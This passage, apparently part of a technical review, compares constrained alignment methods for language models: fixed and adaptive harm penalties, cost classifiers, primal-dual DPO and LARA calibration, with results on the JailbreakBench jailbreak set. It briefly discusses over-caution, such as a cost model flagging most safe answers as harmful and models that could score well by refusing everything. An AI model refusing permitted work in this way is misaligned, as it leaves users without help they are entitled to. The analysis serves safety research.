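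A confidence bound on an average corrects for sampling error, but harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. If 96 responses score −1 for harm and four score +9, the average is −0.6 and the upper bound is about −0.3, so the model meets the constraint even though 4% of its responses are harmful.

The second method, RAD (2026), requires one distribution of costs to *dominate* another. In the simplest form of dominance, the new model may not exceed any cost level more often than a comparison model does. For example, if the comparison model never scores above +5, a new model that scores +9 on ten of 100 responses breaks the rule, regardless of its scores on the other 90.

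The SafeDPO method edits the training data. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, it reverses a preference if people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Safe responses elsewhere cannot offset that correction, but designers can no longer set a limit on harm and check whether the model meets it.

### The case for a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues against adaptive multipliers on three grounds: they need tuning, they can make training unstable, and their guarantees often apply only to an average over many policies. Its alternative is to maximise

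average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

with a fixed λ. This is the exact penalty described earlier, applied to average cost, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones during training.

In the main theorem, λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The best policy then earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy and exceeds the limit by no more than ε. The excess can't be larger than ε because the penalty would then outweigh the largest possible reward and make the total negative. A compliant policy would do better, since it incurs no penalty.

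That last step assumes that the compliant policy's reward is not negative. The theorem allows rewards as low as −R, in which case λ must be at least 2R/ε for the argument to hold. For rewards between −10 and 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 200. The researchers used 20 in their main experiments, a value they chose by trial. The guarantee also covers only the measured cost of the best possible policy, which training may not find.

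The published settings list a limit of −0.4 or −0.5, although the new cost score runs from 0 to 1. If the limit is actually negative, the average cost would always exceed it and the penalty would never switch off, which would make it an ordinary fixed penalty. If the minus sign is only notation and the limit is 0.4, the model could comply even if 40% of its responses had the maximum harm score.

### Separating the penalty from the cost model

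The method also introduces a new cost model, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained models with each combination of cost model and penalty. They tested these models on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The responses were judged by people and by WildGuard, a safety classifier built by another group.

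| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, judged by people | Safe and helpful, judged by people | Safe, judged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Adaptive | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Original | Fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Adaptive | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The new cost model raised the share of safe responses by 14 points with the adaptive multiplier and by 24 with the fixed penalty. Switching from the adaptive multiplier to the fixed penalty raised it by 10.5 points with the original cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. The cost model therefore mattered slightly more. A second test on the researchers' own prompts gave the same ranking.

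WildGuard was not used in training, so this is the most independent check on any of these methods. Its results are close to the human ones in every row. The human judgements of helpfulness make it unlikely that the models scored well with WildGuard by refusing everything.

The evidence against adaptive multipliers is less clear. In another experiment, an adaptive multiplier between 3 and 10 left more than half of the responses to jailbreak prompts in the unsafe region. A fixed penalty of 30 moved all the responses into the safe region but made many of them much less helpful. These differences may be due to the strength of the penalty as much as to whether it was adaptive. A fairer test would search over limits and step sizes for the multiplier as thoroughly as over values of the fixed penalty.

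The new cost model was itself the judge in that experiment, which may exaggerate the benefit of training against it. On a separate set of 120 jailbreak prompts, it rated 18% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe and 88% of the new model's, a gap of 70 points. On JailbreakBench, the gap between the original and new combinations was 34.5 points with human judges and 40.5 with WildGuard. The prompts also differ, so the choice of judge may not explain all of the difference between these gaps.

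Human evaluators also compared the new model with the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 59.5% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, a much smaller advantage than on JailbreakBench.

### A dispute over the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* claims that the original cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says this is unrealistic without tools and suggests calling a locksmith, but the original cost model rates it unsafe.

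On 1,000 labelled examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the researchers found that the original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was 58%, whereas the Peking University team reported 86% for its unified cost model. The two groups may have used different versions, examples or cut-offs, but the gap is large enough to matter when comparing the methods.

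If the original cost model scores most safe responses as harmful, the multiplier should be too high and the chatbot too cautious. But people judged 43% of the Safe RLHF model's responses to JailbreakBench prompts unsafe. This may be because the jailbreak prompts differ from its training prompts, so being over-cautious on the training prompts gave little protection against jailbreaks.

The researchers blame the comparisons in the original cost model's loss. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairs but only five safety labels, so the comparisons might push a safe response's cost above zero just because another response is safer. In their calculation, a safe response compared with one whose cost is −0.9 gets a cost of +0.1.

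This calculation does not match the loss printed in *Safe RLHF*, which includes the labels of both responses again for every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. If each comparison adds one label term for the response in question, that response's best score is −0.45, which is still safe.

The new classifier may instead have an advantage because it began as a chat model with safety training, while the original cost model began as a plain language model. After training on the original data, the new classifier labelled 97% of the 1,000 examples correctly, though it missed eight unsafe responses. The Peking University team had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found that it reduced harm far less than their cost model did. So the form of the loss alone probably does not determine which cost model works better.

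### Training directly on comparisons

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It reverses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives the difference in reward between two responses:

β × (log-ratio of the first − log-ratio of the second),

where a response's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Every policy therefore implies a set of reward differences, and DPO adjusts the policy until these predict people's choices.

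*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* extends this to a harm constraint. It first trains one model on helpfulness comparisons, which provides reward differences. A second model then implies cost differences:

(reward difference − β × difference in log-ratios)/λ.

Training adjusts the second model until the implied cost differences predict which response people considered more harmful. In the earlier example, response A had a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, response B had a reward of 1 and no cost, and β was 1. At λ = 2, the best policy produces B about 2.7 times as often as A, so the difference in log-ratios is −1. The implied cost difference is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the costs in the example. The method uses less memory than Safe RLHF because it trains two models, while Safe RLHF needs three.

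Cost differences cannot show whether average cost is above the limit, so adjusting the multiplier requires other information. In the theoretical version, several people judge whether each of a sample of new responses is safe after each round of training. If a share p of them call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when they are evenly split and about 1 when 73% call it unsafe. The multiplier is adjusted using these human judgements, so an error in the learned cost differences cannot prevent it from responding to a violation.

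The accompanying theorem bounds both the lost reward and the violation of the true cost limit. The bounds shrink with more updates, more safety judgements and comparisons that cover more of the relevant responses. They apply to a policy drawn at random from those produced during training, not to the final one. A second algorithm collects new comparisons during training and adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. Its bounds do not depend on how well the original data cover the relevant responses.

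Collecting human judgements during training is expensive, so the experiments did not use them in this way. One version fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The adaptive version started from the model trained with λ = 2 and updated the multiplier using the unified cost model from *Safe RLHF*. The multiplier therefore rose and fell, as described earlier, in response to that cost model's scores rather than to human judgements of harm.

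The adaptive version took less than an hour of further training and scored significantly better than the model it started from. But the scores in the main comparison came from a reward model and another cost model released by the same project. These models were closely related to the cost model that drove the multiplier, so some of the improvement could reflect shared errors. The researchers also obtained ratings from GPT-4, which had no such connection to the training.

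The same family of cost models may also have favoured a competitor. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, both versions scored below the final Safe RLHF model, which was trained against one of the project's cost models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, both versions scored above every other method in the comparison.

### Calibrating the multiplier without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses the multiplier λ only to choose among its outputs. LARA first generates several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set and scores them for reward and cost. It can then reweight these responses to estimate the average cost of the best KL-penalised policy for any λ.

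This average never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which it equals the limit. In the example with responses A and B, suppose the reference policy produces them equally often and the average cost may not exceed 0.2. The average is 0.27 at λ = 2, which is too high, and 0.12 at λ = 3, which is lower than necessary. Repeatedly halving the interval between them gives λ ≈ 2.39. The search reuses the same responses, so it avoids the oscillation that occurs when a policy and a multiplier are trained together.

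After calibration, the system generates several new responses to each user's prompt and returns the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost, a method called *best-of-N* selection. The LARA paper states that the calibrated multiplier corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem when this method is used. It calls using the score to guide each word during generation a heuristic.

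But best-of-N selection does not follow the same distribution as the policy used for calibration. With a limit of 0.6 in the same example, the calibrated λ is about 0.59, which gives A a net reward of 1.41 and B a net reward of 1. If the system picks the best of ten responses, it returns A unless all ten are B, so the average cost is 0.999. With a limit of 0.2 and λ at 2.39, B has the higher net reward, so the system almost always returns B and the average cost is 0.001. The multiplier is correct for a policy that sometimes chooses the lower-scoring response, but best-of-N selection always picks the highest-scoring response available. Designers would need to measure the average cost under the actual selection rule and adjust λ again.

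The paper also proves that a small calibration set can estimate the ideal λ well, taking the reward and cost models as fixed. It warns that calibration may be unreliable if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. The multiplier does not change during use, so a rise in dangerous requests would not increase the weight on harm.

In its experiments, LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N selection worked best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, and it came close to methods that retrain it. A fair test of such a system needs a judge other than the cost model that selects its responses. If the cost model mistakenly gives a harmful response a low score, best-of-N selection is more likely to return it, and the same cost model would then score it as safe.
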